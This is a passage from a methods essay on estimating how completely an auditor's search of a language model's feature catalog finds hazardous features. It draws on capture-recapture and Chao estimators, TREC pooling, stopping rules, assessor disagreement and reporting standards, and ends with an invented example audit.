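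For a feature catalog, researchers could use rare but harmless expert skills, such as repairing one make of tower clock or reading an obsolete form of shorthand. This would involve four steps:

1. Experts give the model practical tasks and confirm which skills it has.
2. Researchers estimate how often each skill comes up in ordinary text, and choose skills about as rare as the hazards of interest.
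3. The auditor receives a broad instruction, such as "find unusual repair skills", and searches the catalog without knowing what is on the list.
4. A skill counts as found only if the auditor names it and designs a test that confirms it.

These stand-ins should also resemble real hazards in complexity and in the number of names people use for them. They can't reproduce some conditions, such as a publisher's removal of harmful features or the effects of safety training.

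### Comparing two independent searches

An auditor can also estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between two searches. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 12 hazardous features and another team finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's features, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazardous features. If its 10 features are half of the total, there are 20:

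$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of features that each team found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 features, so their combined recall is 80%.

With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate substantially. If the teams had 5 features in common, the estimated total would be 24 and their combined recall 71%. With 7 in common, the estimated total would be about 17 and the recall 88%.

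The formula assumes that one team's chance of finding a feature is the same whether or not the other team finds it. Suppose the catalog contains another 20 hazardous features that neither team could find because the labeler gave them bland labels. The teams' results would be the same, so they would still calculate 80% recall, but their true recall would be 16 out of 40, or 40%.

The error can be just as large when every feature has some chance of being found. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy features and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. On average, each team finds 12 features and the two teams have 8.4 in common, so the formula estimates a total of about 17. Together they find 15.6, which appears to be 91% recall but is only 39% of the 40 features.

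More searches can reduce this error. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a method named after the statistician Anne Chao, which uses the features that only one or two searches found to estimate how many were missed. For $t$ searches, one version is

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{t-1}{t} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

where $S$ is the number of different features found, $f_1$ is the number that exactly one search found, and $f_2$ is the number that exactly two found. With five searches of the catalog in the last example, the average results would be about 22.3 features found, 9.8 of them once and 2.3 twice. The formula then gives a total of about 39, which is very close to the true 40. But it still can't count features that no search could have found, so an auditor should treat the result as a minimum.

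Two searches can also overlap too little. In the earlier power grid example, the label searches found three features and the search with example passages found two different ones. With no overlap, the two-search formula would divide by zero, even though the auditor had found five of the six features. Using very different methods therefore helps find hazards but inflates the estimated total. Overestimating is the safer error because it makes the auditor more cautious, whereas a shared blind spot makes the search look more complete than it is.

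### Pooling results from many searches

Large tests of search software often pool results instead of estimating the total number of relevant documents. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson explain in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* how TREC, a US series of search tests, has done this since the early 1990s. Organizers combine the documents that different systems returned, and assessors judge each one without knowing which systems found it or how highly they ranked it.

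A system's *relative recall* is its share of the relevant items in the pool. In the example with two teams, the team that found 12 of the 16 pooled features has a relative recall of 75%. If a third team added 8 new relevant features to the pool, this would drop to 50%, even though the first team's search hadn't changed.

Relative recall is useful for comparing searches, but it doesn't account for anything outside the pool. How much a pool misses depends on who contributes to it. Saracevic describes a medical study in which three groups of searchers, including librarians and experienced physicians, looked for articles on the same clinical questions. Together they found 1,525 relevant articles, but only 53 of these (3.5%) appeared in all three groups' results. If searches of a feature catalog overlap as little, a pool from a single group of auditors could miss a great deal.

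TREC's tests of legal searches went further by also sampling documents that no team had found. Webber explains that the organizers grouped documents by which teams had found them and sampled the groups at different rates. They sampled the documents that no team had found only sparsely, which left the recall estimates very uncertain. For one topic in the 2009 test, the University of Waterloo's estimated recall was 78%, but Webber's interval runs from 45% to 93%. An auditor who pools several searches should likewise sample the rest of the catalog and report an interval for recall.

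### Deciding when to stop

An auditor who reads features in order of how likely they are to be hazardous has to decide when to stop. The auditor could estimate the total number of hazards from a small random sample at the start and stop after finding that many, but this is risky. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of a reviewer who finds 5 relevant studies in a random sample of 100, estimates that the full collection of 10,000 contains 500, and stops after finding 500, though the true number could be quite different. The method is useless for rare hazards, because a random sample of 100 features will almost certainly contain none, making the estimated total zero.

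Many reviewers instead stop after a long run of irrelevant items. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, tested 15 stopping methods on 81 collections that people had screened in full. Searches that stopped after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row found only 34% of the relevant records on average, because new clusters of relevant records often appeared after long stretches without any. This could easily happen in a feature catalog. After reading every feature about hacking power stations, an auditor might see hundreds of harmless features before reaching one about substations.

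Another method, Quant, relies on the ranking software's own estimates. The software gives every item a probability of being relevant, and *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* explains how to turn these into an estimate of recall:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_{\text{reviewed}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{reviewed}} p_i + \sum_{\text{unreviewed}} p_i}$$

This method works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 30% of the items rated at 30% are relevant. In tests by Repke and colleagues, it stopped too early in more than 90% of simulations. A version that allows for uncertainty in the estimate missed its target in at most 3% of cases.

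Reviewers can also hide known relevant items in the list and stop after finding enough of them. Lewis and colleagues show that reviewers stop too early if they stop as soon as they have found the target share of the hidden items, because a search often reaches that share by luck. With 10 hidden items and a target of 50%, stopping at that point gives an expected recall of about 45% in a large collection. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, a reviewer with 30 hidden items has to find 28 of them, or 93%. With 457 hidden items, finding 380, or 83%, is enough.

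In the comparison, only the test from Callaghan and Müller-Hansen never stopped before reaching its target. Müller-Hansen also worked on the comparison, but the code and simulation data are public, so others can check the result. The test's weakness is that reviewers read more than they need to. With a recall target of 80%, they had found 98% of the relevant records on average by the time they could stop.

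These tests were also much easier than a search for hazardous features. Repke and colleagues excluded many collections in which less than 1% of records were relevant, and in the rest an average of about 5% were relevant. Twenty hazards in a million features is 0.002%, which is 2,500 times lower than that average. The method should still be safe at that rate, but it would rarely let an auditor stop before reading most of the catalog.

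Stopping early would matter less if the missed features only concerned hazards that the auditor had already found. *FOMO* (2021) makes this argument about legal documents. It estimates that at 80% recall there is only a 2.6% chance that the missed documents contain a topic absent from the ones found, rising to 4.3% at 60% recall. But each figure is for a single topic of a particular rarity, and the same formula gives about 8% at 80% recall for a somewhat rarer topic. An audit covering 50 hazards this rare would probably miss about four completely, even though the catalog had features for them. The argument also assumes that documents are missed at random, which is unlikely to be true of features in a label search.

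### When experts disagree about what is hazardous

All of these methods depend on someone deciding which features are hazardous. Experts may disagree about this even when they agree on what each feature responds to. One expert might count a feature for laboratory safety procedures as relevant to biological weapons, while another might consider it harmless.

Saracevic reviews studies of similar disagreements about which documents are relevant. The overlap between people's lists is often around 30%, although it can reach 80% or more among experts in controlled conditions. Each additional judge makes the overlap smaller. Disagreement ended one of the earliest tests of search systems, in the 1950s. Two groups judged the results of 98 searches and reached only 30.9% agreement, even after discussing their differences.

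Such disagreements can change recall substantially. Suppose a search finds 12 features. One expert thinks the catalog has 20 hazardous features, including all 12, so recall is 60%. A stricter expert counts only 10 as hazardous, and the search found 9 of them, so recall is 90%.

Comparisons between searches are more reliable than estimates of a single search's recall. Saracevic describes a study by Ellen Voorhees in which different assessors' lists of relevant documents overlapped by only about 30%, but the ranking of 33 search methods barely changed. An auditor can therefore be more confident about which of two catalogs is better than about the exact recall of either. The main exception is that rankings did change when researchers counted only highly relevant documents. This is worrying for audits, because catalogs may likewise rank differently when only the most severe hazards are counted.

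People also disagree with themselves. Scholer and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical documents that TREC assessors had judged for the same topic. When at least one document in a pair had been marked relevant, the two ratings differed 15% to 24% of the time. Most of the inconsistencies in the two web collections were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant".

Assessors were more likely to rate two copies of a document inconsistently when they had judged many other documents in between. They also tended to repeat their previous rating. In one collection, they rated 20% of all documents relevant, but 42% of those that came right after a relevant one. This is partly because similar documents appeared together, but Scholer and colleagues still found a tendency to repeat ratings in the inconsistent duplicate pairs. Someone checking thousands of features, nearly all harmless,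 may start marking everything harmless out of habit. In an elusion test, one such mistake can turn a failure into a pass.

An auditor can reduce these problems by defining "hazardous" in writing before the search, with examples of borderline cases. The list should repeat some features and include an answer key like the one for testing labelers. Scholer and colleagues recommend similar checks for document assessors. If disagreements remain, the auditor can report recall under both a broad and a strict definition.

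### What an audit should report

Even careful reviewers often leave out the information that others need to judge a search. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 research reviews in which software had excluded some studies without a person reading them. Of these, 57 didn't say how they had decided when to stop. A report on a feature catalog search should include at least the following:

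1. **Scope.** The report lists the hazards the auditor looked for, with definitions, and identifies the model and dictionary. It states which layers the dictionary covers and whether the publisher removed any features.
2. **Labelers.** It names the models or people who wrote the labels, explains how they chose example texts, and gives their agreement on hazard-related features.
3. **Queries.** It includes every query and example passage, the number of results the auditor opened, and the stopping rule. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* advises reviewers to be able to state how confident they are of having reached a given recall.
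4. **Recall at each link and from end to end.** Each figure comes with an interval and the counts behind it.
5. **Results by rarity.** Common and rare hazards have separate figures.
6. **A comparison.** The report shows what a similar audit found without the catalog.

The counts matter because it can be hard to tell from percentages how little an auditor checked. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors who advertise a margin of error of ±5% at 95% confidence when they mean only that they drew a random sample of 385 documents. That margin applies to the share of the collection that is relevant, and the uncertainty about recall can be much larger. If a catalog has 20 hazards in a million features, a random sample of 385 has less than a 1% chance of including even one.

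The report needs to include end-to-end recall because losses multiply across the four links. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives a legal example in which three stages that each find 70% together find only 34%. Reporting each stage's recall as well shows which stage to improve. Golub and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating document indexes directly, as part of the indexers' work, and by how well searches perform.

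An invented audit shows how these results might look. Researchers have confirmed that a model has 60 harmless expert skills, half of them common and half rare, and auditors search the labels for them:

| Stage | Common skills | Rare skills |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that the model has | 30 | 30 |
| At least one feature in the catalog | 29 | 15 |
| A label that names the skill | 24 | 10 |
| A query that returns the label | 21 | 7 |
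| Auditor recognizes and confirms the skill | 19 | 5 |

Overall recall is 24 out of 60, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. Recall is 63% for common skills (46% to 78%) but only 17% for rare ones (7% to 34%), so the average describes neither group well. For rare skills, the biggest loss comes from features missing from the dictionary, so improving the dictionary would help more than improving the search software.

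To learn whether the catalog is worth using, the researchers could have a second group of auditors look for the same skills without it, with the same time and computing budget. The list should also include some skills that the model lacks, so the researchers can count false alarms. Suppose the second group finds 20 skills, and the group with the catalog misses 4 of those but finds 8 others. The catalog seems to have helped, but with only 60 skills, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 340 skills to have an 80% chance of confirming an improvement of this size.
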